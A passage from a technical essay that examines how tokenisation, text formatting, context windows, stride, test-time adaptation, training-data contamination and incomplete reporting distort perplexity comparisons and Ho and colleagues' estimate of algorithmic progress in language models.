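The same paper then makes this error in the other direction. It treats a comparison with GPT-2 as fair because GPT-2 also uses sub-words, but GPT-2's published scores are per word. The best model of Wang and colleagues has a perplexity of 20.42 per sub-word on WikiText-103, apparently better than the 22.05 of the 762-million-parameter GPT-2. At 1.10 sub-words per word, 20.42 per sub-word is about 28 per word, which is worse than the 26.37 of the smaller, 345-million-parameter version.

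That model should not have affected the eight-month estimate, since Ho and colleagues excluded models found by automated architecture search. They do expect the switch to sub-words to appear in their data as a one-time change that may exaggerate progress from about the time of GPT. The size of the exaggeration depends on how many of the later papers failed to convert their scores. The GPT-2 and Megatron-LM papers, at least, did convert theirs.

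### Unknown words, numbers and capitals

Sub-word models can represent any text. Older word-based models had a fixed list of words, called a closed vocabulary, and replaced any word not on the list with a special marker. Predicting the marker is much easier than predicting the rare word it replaced, because the model only has to predict that some unusual word comes next.

*CoTK* (2020), which presents a toolkit for evaluating text generation, explains why this is unfair to models with larger vocabularies. If one model's list includes "Prague" and another's does not, the first has to predict "Prague" while the second gets credit for predicting the marker. The toolkit corrects for this by dividing the marker's probability evenly among the rare words it might stand for. If there are $|R|$ of them, the loss on a rare word becomes

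$$-\ln \frac{p(\text{unknown})}{|R|} = -\ln p(\text{unknown}) + \ln |R|$$

With 1,000 rare words, the correction adds 6.9 to the loss each time the unknown-word marker is the right answer. The marker makes up 4.8% of Penn Treebank, so the average loss would rise by 0.33 and the perplexity by about 39%. On WikiText-103, where the marker makes up 0.4% of the text, perplexity would rise by only about 3%. The correction crudely assumes that all the rare words are equally likely, but it shows how much a closed vocabulary can lower the reported perplexity.

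Evaluators can also leave the unknown markers out of the average. Skeptric notes that comparing results fairly on these older datasets requires knowing which rule each group followed.

Penn Treebank's other simplifications have mixed effects. Every number is replaced with the letter N, so a model never has to predict whether a company's profit was 12 or 47 million dollars. Lowercasing the text also makes the task easier by turning "The" and "the" into the same token, but it removes a clue that a word is part of a name. Removing the punctuation may even raise perplexity, because commas and full stops are often easier to predict than the words that remain.

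All of this favours models trained on text prepared the same way, in which N and the unknown-word marker are among the most common words. GPT-2 was trained on ordinary web pages, and the marker occurred only 26 times in its 40 billion bytes of training text. The usual preparation of Penn Treebank therefore probably makes the improvement from benchmark-trained models to web-trained ones look smaller than it was. This is also drift, but in the opposite direction from unconverted sub-word scores, which exaggerate progress.

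### Undoing the formatting of WikiText

WikiText is formatted differently from normal text. It has a space before each comma and full stop, and it writes hyphenated words like "role-playing" as "role @-@ playing". A model trained on WikiText learns these conventions quickly, but one trained on web pages gives them a low probability at first, which raises its perplexity for reasons that have little to do with how well it predicts English.

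OpenAI's de-tokenizers restore more natural spacing before the model reads the text. They are invertible, so the original can be reconstructed exactly from the cleaned version, and the probability of the cleaned text can be used as the probability of the original. The total log probability must still be divided by the original number of tokens. *Megatron-LM* states that it counts these tokens before the clean-up.

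Ho and colleagues put the gain from de-tokenizers on WikiText-103 at about 10%, a figure that is often repeated. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* reports a gain of 2.5 to 5 perplexity points for GPT-2. If that range applies to the WikiText-103 score of 17.48, the perplexity without de-tokenizers would have been 20.0 to 22.5, and the gain is 13 to 22%. On Penn Treebank, where GPT-2 scored 35.76, the same range would mean a gain of 7 to 12%. So 10% is the right order of magnitude, but it may be too low for WikiText-103.

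This comparison is cleaner than the one with the LSTM because it uses the same model and test text with and without the clean-up, and divides by the number of original units both times. The result doesn't transfer to every model, because a model that learned WikiText's spacing in training would gain little from the clean-up. For a web-trained model, de-tokenisation mostly removes a handicap that the older models never had. Some groups removed this handicap and others did not, which is a problem when their scores are combined in a long trend.

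Formatting can greatly change a model's score. Magnusson and colleagues tested one model on two collections of academic papers with overlapping content, and its perplexity was 14 on one and 391,171 on the other. They warn that differences in how a dataset's makers processed the text can look like differences in what a model knows.

### The One Billion Word Benchmark

The One Billion Word Benchmark, released in 2013, was damaged in a way that a de-tokenizer cannot repair. Its makers took news text from a 2011 web crawl, split it into single sentences and shuffled them. One sentence in it is "Well, Dexter caught up with me." Earlier sentences in the original article presumably made clear who Dexter was, but a model has no way to know this from the shuffled text.

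GPT-2 set records on seven of the eight language modelling datasets that OpenAI tried. The exception was this one, where the largest version had a perplexity of 42.16 against a previous best of 21.8. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* suggests two likely reasons. The benchmark has by far the most training text, which helps models that train on it, and its preparation is among the most destructive, because shuffling removes all structure longer than a sentence. A model that is good at using long passages gets no credit for it here. (How much text a model can see affects scores on the other test sets too.)

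The benchmark's age causes a different problem. In *No News is Good News*, Ngo, Araújo and colleagues (2021) trained transformers with 128 million parameters on pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Each model had the same architecture and number of training steps, and was trained on 10 gigabytes of text from 2013, 2016 or 2020. Models trained on later pages had worse perplexity on the benchmark.

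This directly demonstrates drift with no change in method. A series of otherwise identical models, each trained on the web of its own year, would appear to get worse. The experiment can't separate the effect of new events and names from that of other changes in the archive's contents. Ngo and colleagues conclude that the benchmark can still test how well a model learns a fixed body of text, but not its general ability to model language.

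Ho and colleagues did not use the One Billion Word Benchmark, so these problems do not directly affect their estimate. But Penn Treebank also consists of old news articles, from 1989, and web-trained models may score worse on it for the same reason. Unlike the One Billion Word Benchmark, it keeps its sentences in order.

### What the vocabulary control can detect

To check whether tokenisation had distorted their estimate, Ho and colleagues added the term $\gamma \ln V$ to their formula, where $V is the vocabulary size and $\gamma$ is a fitted coefficient. The logarithm is a natural choice because a model that guesses evenly among $V$ tokens has a loss of exactly $\ln V$. The median halving time with this term was 5.5 months, with a 90% interval of 2.6 to 11.8, compared with 6.1 months under the preferred formula, which lacked it. The two versions predicted held-out scores about equally well.

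Ho and colleagues suggest that the term makes little difference because papers that use the same test set mostly use similar vocabularies. This is plausible, but it would also make the check weak. If vocabulary size hardly varies within a test set, the new term mainly describes differences between test sets, which the preferred formula already covers with separate constants.

Vocabulary size does not show whether a paper calculated perplexity by dividing the total loss by the number of words or by the number of sub-word tokens. Suppose two groups test the same GPT-2 model on WikiText-103, and one reports a perplexity of 17.48 per word while the other reports 13.4 per sub-word token. The vocabulary has 50,257 tokens in both cases, so controlling for vocabulary size does not remove the difference between the scores.

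A single $\gamma$ also can't correct for the switch to sub-words on all the test sets. Moving from the standard word list to GPT-2's tokeniser shrinks the vocabulary on WikiText-103 from 268,000 to about 50,000, but enlarges it on Penn Treebank from 10,000 to about 50,000. Unconverted sub-word scores would be too low on both, but the vocabulary control would push the predicted losses in opposite directions.

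The control also can't detect de-tokenisation or different rules for scoring unknown words if the vocabulary size stays the same. The 5.5-month result is decent evidence that vocabulary size itself doesn't drive the estimate, but it provides very little evidence about normalisation. Testing that would require a record of the divisor used for each score.

### Attempts to make perplexities comparable

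The simplest solution is to compare only models with the same tokeniser. *The Pile* (2021), which introduced a large and varied collection of training text, could compare GPT-2 and GPT-3 directly because they share one. For models that do not, Taylor and McCoy proposed the Weighted Perplexity Benchmark. It uses the same conversion as for words, but the reference unit is a token of Llama 3. If Llama 3's tokeniser cuts the text into $n_A$ tokens and another model's cuts it into $n_B$, then

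$$\text{normalised PPL}_B = (\text{PPL}_B)^{\,n_B/n_A}$$

They applied this to 18 models on WikiText-2, all run with the same software. Mixtral's tokeniser produces 13.8% more tokens than Llama 3's, so normalisation raises Mixtral 8x7B's perplexity by 21.6%, from 4.10 to 4.99. This changes the ranking, because Mixtral 8x7B looks clearly better than Google's Gemma 3 27B before the adjustment (4.10 against 4.74) but slightly worse afterwards (4.99 against 4.90). Using Llama 3 as the reference affects the size of the figures but not the order of the models.

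The larger Mixtral 8x22B uses the same number of tokens, but its perplexity rises by only 16.3%. The adjustment multiplies the loss by a fixed factor, so it changes the perplexity of a weak model more than that of a strong one. Comparisons with older models, which have higher losses, are therefore especially sensitive to an error in the token count.

Taylor and McCoy acknowledge that they tested only one dataset and a limited set of models. Their method also assumes that total loss is a fair measure for any tokeniser, although some tokenisers may make prediction easier or harder. It does not correct for differences in formatting, so two groups could normalise perfectly and still report different scores because only one ran a de-tokeniser.

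Magnusson and colleagues are stricter. In Paloma, they recommend that researchers train models with one fixed vocabulary, that of GPT-NeoX-20B with three added tokens, and use bits per byte only when this is impossible, as with models that someone else has already trained. They argue that dividing by bytes only partly solves the problem, because the vocabulary also determines which sequences a model can give probability to. They also standardise the evaluation format by running each document through the model separately and splitting documents that are too long into non-overlapping pieces.

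Paloma's rules make new comparisons much more reliable, but they require training new models, so they offer little help with a 2017 recurrent network whose published score is all that remains. Even Paloma includes Penn Treebank with its unknown markers, so a consistent procedure there still measures how well a model handles an unusual version of *Wall Street Journal* text.

Old perplexity scores on the standard test sets can sometimes be converted to a common unit. Because the texts are public, anyone can count the sub-words and convert the score if the paper names its tokeniser and states that its perplexity is per sub-word. If the paper reports a perplexity without these details, the conversion is a guess.

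## How context length, test-time learning and training data change a score

Two groups can test the same model on the same tokens and still report different perplexities, because a model usually predicts better when it has more of the preceding text. A transformer can read only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window. GPT-2's window holds 1,024 tokens and the WikiText test set has about 246,000, so evaluators have to split the text into pieces.

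### Windows and stride

The fastest way to score a long text is to cut it into windows that don't overlap and score each one separately. The model predicts the first tokens in each window badly because they have little or no context before them. Press, Smith and Lewis (2020) call this the "early token curse" in *Shortformer*. Only half of the tokens in a 128-token window have at least 64 others before them, compared with about 94% in a 1,024-token window.

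A sliding window reduces the problem because each window overlaps with the previous one. The stride is the number of tokens the window moves each time. After the first window, only the tokens new to the window count towards the score, and the others serve as context. With a window of $L$ tokens and a stride of $S$, every token scored after the first window has at least $L - S$ tokens of context.

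A diagram in *Train Short, Test Long* (2021), the paper that introduced ALiBi, shows a text of eight words and a window of four. A hypothetical model has a loss of 6.0 on a word with nothing before it, 5.0 with one word before it, 4.5 with two and 4.2 with three.

| Stride | Windows | Preceding words available for words 1 to 8 | Average loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (no overlap) | 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, 1, 2, 3 | 4.93 | 138 |
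| 2 | 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 | 4.64 | 103 |
| 1 | 5 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 4.56 | 96 |

The model and the text are the same in every row. Real windows are much longer, so the differences are smaller. Press and colleagues trained versions of one transformer with different window lengths and scored each version in two ways on the validation text of WikiText-103:

| Window length in tokens | 128 | 512 | 1,024 | 3,072 |
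|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity with no overlap | 23.81 | 20.10 | 19.11 | 18.65 |
| Perplexity with a stride of 1 | 19.76 | 18.41 | 17.97 | 17.92 |
| Reduction | 17% | 8% | 6% | 4% |

Hugging Face's documentation page *Perplexity of fixed-length models* has an example with a larger effect. The second-largest GPT-2 has a perplexity of 19.44 on WikiText-2 with no overlap and 16.44 with a stride of 512, a 15% reduction. Ho and colleagues cite this page for their estimate that realistic strides change perplexity by about 10%. That is a fair middle value, and about as much as they attribute to a year of algorithmic progress.

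According to the documentation, 19.44 is close to the 19.93 in OpenAI's GPT-2 paper. The match is partly luck, because the two figures are in different units and the text was prepared differently for each.

It is unclear whether changes in stride have made long-run progress look faster or slower than it was. The 3,072-token model is almost 300 times slower to evaluate with a stride of one than with no overlap. Ho and colleagues think evaluators used longer strides for larger models because testing them takes more computation, which would raise later perplexities and hide some progress. But *Train Short, Test Long* reports that by 2021 almost all papers with WikiText-103 results used sliding windows. If earlier transformer papers used them less, the change would exaggerate progress.

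The dataset behind the eight-month estimate probably mixes the two procedures. Ho and colleagues tested 25 models themselves with lm-eval, a widely used evaluation program. According to *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), lm-eval uses non-overlapping windows, so those 25 models may look somewhat worse than models from papers that used overlap. Recurrent networks can avoid the problem because they carry their running summary from one piece of text to the next.

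A model's score can improve without any change to the model, as happened in Parameter Golf, a contest OpenAI ran in spring 2026. Contestants had ten minutes on eight GPUs to train a language model that fitted into 16 megabytes, which was scored in bits per byte on web text. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) report in *Parameter Golf* that the best verified score fell from 1.2244 to 1.058 in six weeks. Scoring the text with a sliding window and a stride of 64 tokens, instead of in separate blocks of 1,024, lowered the score by 0.032, about a fifth of the total improvement. This took 16 times as many passes through the model.

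*Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) proposes a standard stride of a quarter of the window, which gives each token an average of seven-eighths of the full context. This makes the procedure more consistent, but a model with a longer window still gets more text.

### Longer context as progress or as an easier test

Context windows have grown quickly. *The Context Length Observation* (Rickard, 2023) lists 512 tokens for the first GPT in 2018, 1,024 for GPT-2, 2,048 for GPT-3 and up to 128,000 for GPT-4 in late 2023. Since more context lowers the loss, some of the improvement attributed to algorithms in the eight-month estimate may come from longer windows.

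Ho and colleagues made a rough calculation of how much. They combined estimates of typical context lengths over the years with published formulas for how loss depends on context. One formula comes from Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models*, who extended the windows of Meta's Llama 2 models to as many as 32,768 tokens:

$$L(c) = \left(\frac{\alpha}{c}\right)^{\beta} + \gamma$$

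Here $c$ is the context length and $\gamma$ is the loss that no amount of context would remove. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are not the exponents of the earlier scaling law. For the 70-billion-parameter model, doubling the context multiplies the first term by about 0.7 and leaves $\gamma$ unchanged.

The calculation suggested that a year's growth in context length lowers the loss by 10 to 60% as much as a year of algorithmic progress does. Ho and colleagues got similar results with an older formula by Jared Kaplan and colleagues. The range is wide because the result depends on how quickly context lengths grew, and the lengths evaluators used on the old test sets are uncertain.

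The results of Press and colleagues allow a rough check of the 10 to 60% range. Doubling the window from 512 to 1,024 tokens lowers perplexity by 4.9% with no overlap and by 2.4% with a stride of one. If windows doubled every year, these reductions would be about half or a quarter of the 10% yearly reduction credited to algorithms. But tripling the window from 1,024 to 3,072 tokens lowers perplexity by only 2.4% and 0.3%, respectively. The upper end of the range therefore seems too high for the later years, at least on these test sets.

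The length of the texts limits the benefit of a longer context window. WikiText-103 articles average about 3,600 tokens, and the *Wall Street Journal* stories in the Penn Treebank average about 400 words. A window much longer than an article mostly adds text from unrelated articles.

There is a good case for counting longer context as real progress, because researchers had to find position encodings that work over long distances and more efficient ways to compute attention, the operation by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens. A longer window alone might not have helped an older model. *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (2025) trained small GPT-2-style models on 200 to 750 million tokens and found that validation loss rose once the training context passed an optimal length, which was longer for models with more training data. Ho and colleagues also suggest that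 longer context may have been a fairly important algorithmic improvement.

However, much of the measured gain comes from cutting the text in fewer places. In the table above, going from a 128-token window to a 3,072-token one lowers the loss by 0.24 when the windows don't overlap. With a stride of one, which gives every token as much context as the model can take, the reduction is only 0.10, about 60% smaller.

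*Train Short, Test Long* found something similar with a single trained model. An ALiBi model trained on 512-token pieces had a validation perplexity of 19.73 on pieces of that length and 18.40 on pieces of 3,072 tokens. With a stride of one, its perplexity rose from 17.98 to 18.30 between the same two lengths. In the first test, the longer pieces left a smaller share of tokens near the start of a piece, where the model has little context for its predictions (the "early token curse"), but the model probably made no use of the more distant text.

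Long windows can also take extra compute that the $6ND$ formula leaves out. Press and colleagues' transformer trained half as fast with 3,072-token windows as with 256-token ones. The omission matters less for very large models. Xiong and colleagues note that attention becomes the main use of compute in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 only when windows exceed about 49,000 tokens.

A reasonable compromise would be to count the gain that remains with a stride of one as progress and treat the rest as a change in the test. The eight-month estimate makes no such adjustment, since Ho and colleagues did not control for context length. The choice of stride hardly matters for the newest models, because a million-token window could hold the entire WikiText test set. The programmer Simon Willison noted in 2025 that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all had models with windows of that size. However, a score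 obtained with the whole test set in one window would not be comparable with GPT-2's.

### Dynamic evaluation, caches and retrieval

Most evaluations keep the model fixed throughout the test. In dynamic evaluation, the model continues to train on the test text as it goes along. The evaluator divides the text into segments $s_1, s_2, \ldots$, scores each segment with the current weights, and only then updates the weights on that segment:

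$$\theta_{i+1} = \theta_i - \eta \nabla L(s_i; \theta_i)$$

Here $\theta_i$ stands for the weights used to score segment $i$, and $\eta$ is the size of the update. This method is legitimate because the model predicts every token before training on it. The updates help because articles repeat themselves. A model that gives a low probability to a ship's unusual name at the start of an article can give it a higher probability by the end.

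A cache has a similar effect without changing the weights. It stores recent words and makes them more likely to come up again, usually by averaging two sets of predictions:

$$p = \lambda\, p_{\text{model}} + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{cache}}$$

Retrieval extends this idea to a much larger store, often the whole training set. The system looks for earlier passages that resemble the current one and raises the probability of the words that followed them. *Train Short, Test Long* reports that one such system, kNN-LM, has a perplexity of 15.79 on the WikiText-103 test set, compared with 18.70 for the corresponding ordinary transformer. Both have 247 million parameters.

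(Some transformers, such as Transformer-XL, also keep a "cache" of their internal calculations from the previous window. This only lengthens the context and does not add a second set of predictions.)

Scores obtained with dynamic evaluation or retrieval measure a model together with a procedure for using the test text or a store of other text, so parameters and training data do not fully describe the resources used. Dynamic evaluation uses extra training compute during the test, and a retrieval store holds information that an ordinary model would have to keep in its parameters. Dynamic evaluation scores also depend on the order of the text, because a model gains less from what it has just learned if the next sentence is about something else.

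Ho and colleagues excluded models with retrieval or caches because they expected them to scale differently. They do not list dynamic evaluation among the exclusions, but they say they removed non-standard evaluations, which may have covered it. They note that adaptation during the test sometimes changes results by about as much as de-tokenization does. They expect this mostly to add noise, but accept that it could inflate the estimate if the methods improved over time.

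Parameter Golf had explicit rules for test-time learning and retrieval. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes a valid entry that scored each piece of text first, adapted only to text it had already scored, and reset the model at the end of each document. The contest also required any training data used for retrieval to fit within the 16-megabyte limit, according to the FAQ entry *What exactly counts toward the 16MB artifact size?* Counting this data as part of the model is a sensible way to make retrieval comparable with ordinary models.

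Even with rules, the limit of acceptable adaptation is hard to define. In *Return to the Competition*, the contestant Maio describes fitting 1,536 parameters to 96 tokens in each window, or 16 parameters per token. After 64 steps, his score was 0.66 bits per byte, far below the verified record of 1.058. He wondered at what point this became memorising the test set, and decided not to submit it.

Paudel and Sheshappanavar left out 48 entries that scored below 0.9 bits per byte because they suspected leakage. Among the 429 remaining entries that scored below 1.10, those that mixed the neural model with predictions from counts of short token sequences had by far the largest advantage, averaging 0.080 better than the others. Their average was therefore below 1.02, which is better than the best verified score, so the advantage must come at least partly from scores that the organisers had not verified.

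### From the benchmark's own training set to the web

Most early models in Ho and colleagues' dataset trained only on the benchmark's own training set, which came from the same newspaper or encyclopedia as the test. Later models first train on a large and varied collection of text, a stage called pretraining, and some, like GPT-2, never train on the benchmark's training set.

Ho and colleagues regard the overall effect of this change on scores as somewhat ambiguous, because a web-trained model has far more text to learn from, but less of it resembles the test.

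The choice of pretraining texts can greatly affect a model's score. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment from *The Pile* with a 1.3-billion-parameter model similar to GPT-3. With the total amount of training text fixed, including Wikipedia and other high-quality sources reduced perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59. That is a 32% reduction, equivalent to nearly four years of progress if perplexity falls 10% a year.

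Some of the reduction may come from text that is better for training in general, and some from the fact that WikiText consists of Wikipedia articles. The comparison can't separate the two, and the fitted formula would count either as algorithmic progress. But a gain specific to Wikipedia is weak evidence of how efficiently models learn anything else.

OpenAI left Wikipedia out of GPT-2's training text, but later developers commonly included it. Ho and colleagues expect a small number of models from the period between these two practices to have worse WikiText scores as a result. This would make later models' improvement look larger than it was. Adding Wikipedia should have much less effect on Penn Treebank scores.

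### Exposure to the test set

The WikiText test articles come from Wikipedia, so a copy of Wikipedia will normally contain some version of them. Training a model on that copy may expose it to the test text, which would lower its perplexity without making it better at predicting new text.

To check for this, Ho and colleagues classified their models by whether each had trained on a benchmark's training set, its test set, both or neither. About 2% had trained on neither, around 85% on the training set only, and the rest on both. When they refitted the preferred formula to the 85% alone, the median halving time was 5.7 months (90% interval 1.7 to 12.6), compared with 6.1 months (3.3 to 11.3) for all the models.

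This is fairly good evidence that exposure to the test set did not create the trend, although the wider interval does not rule out a substantial effect. The classification is only as accurate as the available information about each model's training data.

The 85% figure is also hard to reconcile with the same appendix's statement that most models in the dataset had pretrained on larger collections of text. A model trained on a broad web collection would normally have seen both the training and test articles in WikiText or neither, unless its developers removed the test articles or later trained it on the benchmark. If the classification is right, most of the 85% probably trained directly on a benchmark. The refit would then be a stronger check than Ho and colleagues suggest, because it would also remove much of the effect of the move to web pretraining, but we would learn less from it about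 the large models of recent years.

*Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed* (2025) reports a controlled comparison of language models trained with and without books that contain test sentences from LibriSpeech, a speech recognition benchmark. The exposed models had lower perplexity on the leaked sentences and higher perplexity on sentences that had not leaked. The difference on leaked sentences stayed about the same when the researchers increased the total training data. So a few test articles may still affect perplexity even in a very large training collection, though the size of the effect may be different for WikiText.

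Penn Treebank may appear less in training data than WikiText does. *Self-Correction Makes LLMs Better Parsers* (2025) examined three test sets for parsing, the task Penn Treebank was annotated for. It used a measure based on the 20% of tokens in a sentence to which a model assigns the lowest probability. These probabilities tend to be higher if the model was trained on the text. By this measure, all three sets looked less familiar to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model than Wikipedia sentences did. This is weak evidence, because a sentence that is hard to predict can also look unfamiliar.

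Developers who remove test material from their training data may not remove the WikiText or Penn Treebank test sets. For example, *FLUX* (2026), which presents a method for preparing web text, describes a search of about 62 million documents that found 243 overlapping with nine benchmarks. The benchmarks were all sets of questions or reasoning tasks and did not include WikiText or Penn Treebank, so a model trained on the cleaned collection could still have seen the WikiText test articles.

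## Missing figures and reporting habits in the published record

Researchers can't use a published perplexity to estimate compute efficiency unless the paper also gives the model's size and the amount of training data. Many papers leave out one of these figures or give it ambiguously, so Ho and colleagues had to fill gaps and decide which models to keep. Some of these choices can cut the estimated halving time by more than half.

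### From 226 papers to about 231 models

Ho and colleagues searched for papers with results on any of their three test sets. They found 226 papers that reported a token-level perplexity for about 410 models in total. For 370 of these models, they also had a publication date, a parameter count and the size of the training set. Their analysis covers about 231 models.

Ho and colleagues do not fully account for the roughly 140 models missing between the last two figures. The rule against retrieval and caches presumably removed some of them. The researchers also excluded compressed or pruned models, models with architectures found by automated search, and distilled models, which learn by imitating another model.

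The main fit includes at most three models per paper. According to the main text, this limit removed about 50 models, but an appendix gives 35. It is also unclear whether the 231 models were counted before or after the limit was applied. The main text implies before, which would leave 180 to 200 in the fit. But the paper also counts 103 transformers and 127 other models "after preprocessing", a total of 230, which suggests that the 231 were counted after.

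If a paper had several models, Ho and colleagues included those that differed greatly in size or method, or that covered another benchmark. From papers with ten or more models, they gave priority to the lowest perplexity in each category, which authors often print in bold. This is a sensible way to avoid near-duplicates, but it favours each paper's best result. If later researchers tried more variants before reporting the best one, the rule would make progress look slightly faster than it was.

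Some parameter counts are also indirect. If a paper gave no count but followed a well-known model, Ho and colleagues used that model's count. Otherwise they took a figure from another paper or, for some recurrent networks, calculated one from the layer sizes. Small errors in these counts matter little, because with the published parameter exponent of 0.083, a count that is 20% too high changes the parameter term of the loss by only 1.5%.

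The number of epochs, or passes through the training set, is harder to recover. When a paper did not give it, they estimated it as

$$\text{epochs} = \frac{\text{context length} \times \text{batch size} \times \text{training steps}}{\text{tokens in the training set}}$$

For example, a network that processes 64 sequences of 35 tokens at each step goes through Penn Treebank's 929,590 training tokens about once every 415 steps, so 40,000 steps make about 96 passes. If the paper leaves out the number of steps, the formula can't be used to calculate the number of passes.

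### Few models before 2017

Ho and colleagues describe a trend that starts in 2012, but they acknowledge that their data are relatively sparse before 2017. The earliest model with known training compute dates from 2014.

Early models strongly influence a trend because there are few of them and they are far from the average date. Suppose a dataset has 95 models spread evenly from 2017 to 2023 and five from 2013. In a simple straight-line fit, a model's influence on the slope depends on its distance from the average date, and the five early models account for 43% of the total squared distance. If those five had unusual evaluations or poor tuning, the other 95 could not fully correct the error.

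To look for a change in pace, Ho and colleagues allowed the rate of progress to differ before and after a chosen year. When they chose 2017, progress was much slower before that year than after it, but the difference was usually marginal when they chose 2016, 2018, 2019 or 2020.

The apparent acceleration in 2017, the year the transformer appeared, more likely comes from a few early models with a lot of influence on that year's result than from a real jump. A real jump should also have some effect when the dividing line is a year too early or too late. Ho and colleagues conclude that there is no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, but they warn that the test could easily miss a smaller one. It is equally hard to show that the rate was steady from 2012 onwards, since the eight-month halving time mostly describes 2017 to 2023.

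### What counts as training data

Ho and colleagues measured training data by the size of the training set and by the total number of tokens processed ("tokens seen"). They also tried a compromise that gives repeated passes less weight, based on work by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, who found that the benefit of repetition drops significantly beyond four passes.

Calculating either tokens seen or the compromise requires the number of passes over the training data, which was unknown for around 100 models. Ho and colleagues either dropped these models or assumed a single pass. For each choice, the table gives the median halving time in months, with 95% intervals, from the March 2024 preprint and the published paper.

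| Definition of training data | Preprint | Published paper |
|---|---|---|
| Size of training set (preferred) | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 (2.6 to 14.8) |
| Tokens seen, unknown cases dropped | 3.5 (1.4 to 20.9) | 3.0 (0.9 to 22.0) |
| Tokens seen, one pass assumed | 9.1 (4.8 to 16.9) | 1.7 (−7.3 to 20.2) |
| Diminishing returns, unknown cases dropped | 5.7 (1.7 to 28.0) | 3.4 (0.9 to 10.9) |
| Diminishing returns, one pass assumed | 9.2 (4.8 to 18.1) | 5.8 (2.4 to 16.4) |

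(Another appendix of the published paper gives the preferred interval as 2.4 to 14.8.)

The published estimate for tokens seen, with one pass assumed, has a median that implies extremely fast progress, yet Ho and colleagues correctly describe the result as showing no statistically significant progress. Both are possible because a halving time grows towards infinity as progress slows to nothing, then becomes negative if progress reverses. The interval's negative lower end means at least a few of the 100 resampled datasets implied a decline.

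The assumption of one pass through the training data is probably the main problem. Small recurrent networks often go through their training set many times, so the assumption can understate the tokens they processed by a factor of a hundred or more. Two nearly identical networks with the same loss might then appear to have used 0.9 million and 90 million tokens, which would bias the fit towards finding that extra data hardly helps. Ho and colleagues also suspect the assumption is poor under this definition.

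Dropping the unknown cases avoids false entries but loses over 40% of the models. The central values from a fit to the remaining models are also not believable, because they imply that models became about 50 times better at using data each year and about 40% worse at using parameters.

The version with diminishing returns is arguably the best of the three definitions in principle, because a second pass over the same text is worth something, but less than new text. Its estimates of 3.4 and 5.8 months are compatible with the preferred 6.1, but the two differ only because the researchers handled missing figures differently in each.

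### Several models from one paper

Models from the same paper usually share code, text preparation and an evaluation procedure. If the procedure is lenient, all their scores will be too low, and a fit that treats the scores as independent will produce uncertainty estimates that are too small. The original collection included 14 models from the paper on Meta's OPT model family.

Besides limiting each paper to three models, Ho and colleagues tried a fit that keeps all the models and estimates how strongly the errors within a paper are correlated. It assumes the same correlation $\rho$ between any two models from one paper and none between models from different papers. The estimated correlation was about 0.45. This method gave a median halving time of 8.1 months in the preprint but 4.5 months in the published paper.

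They say that a correlation of 0.45 is not very strong, but it greatly reduces what extra models can add. For estimating an average, $n$ equally correlated models are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.45$, three models are worth about 1.6 and the 14 OPT models about 2.0. No number of models from one paper can be worth more than 2.2.

All the models in a paper have the same publication date, so beyond their average they add little information about change over time. The number of papers therefore matters more than the number of models for estimating the trend. Models from the same paper are more useful for estimating the effect of size, because comparing a large one with a small one cancels out any quirk of evaluation they share.

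The correlation also roughly shows how much papers differ for reasons the formula leaves out. The preferred formula's typical error is about 0.22 in loss. If 45% of the variance is shared by all the results in a paper, the typical shared error is about 0.15, or 16% in perplexity. That is similar to the effect of changing the stride or de-tokenising the text, although some of this error must come from real differences in the quality of the methods.

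### Changes between the preprint and the published paper

Ho and colleagues say their results changed after the preprint because they rechecked the data and fixed the errors they found, and because they changed how they pool estimates from different formulas.

The new pooling method can't explain why the preferred estimate fell from 8.4 months to 6.1, because that estimate comes from a single formula. The formula is the same in both versions, and the strength of regularisation appears to be too, judging by the reported prediction errors. The likely cause is therefore the data corrections. Ho and colleagues do not list them, but the numbers of papers and models are the same in both versions, so the corrections probably changed recorded values more than the list of models.

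The pooled median changed much less, from 7.8 months to 7.5, but its 95% interval widened from 1.5–17.6 months to 0.9–24.6. The preprint pooled the ten best combinations of formula and regularisation strength, so the same formula could appear several times. The published version uses nearly every formula once, including some that predict less well. This change probably explains much of the extra width, but the new figures also use the corrected data, and the paper does not separate the two effects.

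Other revisions have no explanation. The estimated gain from the 2022 scaling law fell from a range of 1.75- to 4-fold to a range of 1.25- to 1.6-fold, even though that calculation does not use the dataset of scores. The prediction error of the formula based only on total compute fell from 0.72 to about 0.055, while the errors of the other formulas changed little. Ho and colleagues must therefore have changed some calculations as well as the data, so data corrections may not explain the whole change in the preferred estimate.

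The researchers correctly note that the change was well within their earlier uncertainty range, but it is still large in practical terms. A halving time of 8.4 months means a 2.7-fold gain each year, and one of 6.1 months means a 3.9-fold gain. After the researchers rechecked largely the same papers, the implied total gain over nine years rose nearly thirtyfold, from about 7,400-fold to 210,000-fold.

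The headline figure was about eight months in both the preprint and the published abstract, so readers of the abstracts would not notice that the estimate behind it had changed. In the preprint, the figure was close to the preferred formula's median, and the interval of 5 to 14 months came from that formula. The published abstract uses the pooled estimate, with an interval of about 2 to 22 months. In May 2026, the summary by Ho and colleagues on Epoch AI's website still gave the older interval.

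### Tuning old and new models equally

Even a complete and accurate record can mislead if researchers put more effort into tuning some models than others. Training a network involves choosing settings called hyperparameters, such as the size of each update and the strength of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network to prevent memorisation. Researchers usually tune a new design carefully, but they may reuse existing settings for the older design they compare it with.

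In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) tested how much this matters. They used the same automatic tuning program and parameter budget for the standard LSTM and two newer recurrent designs, the recurrent highway network and one found by automated architecture search. The table shows test perplexities at 24 million parameters, next to earlier published scores for models of 24 to 28 million.

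| Design | Penn Treebank, earlier score | Penn Treebank, tuned | WikiText-2, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 65.9 |
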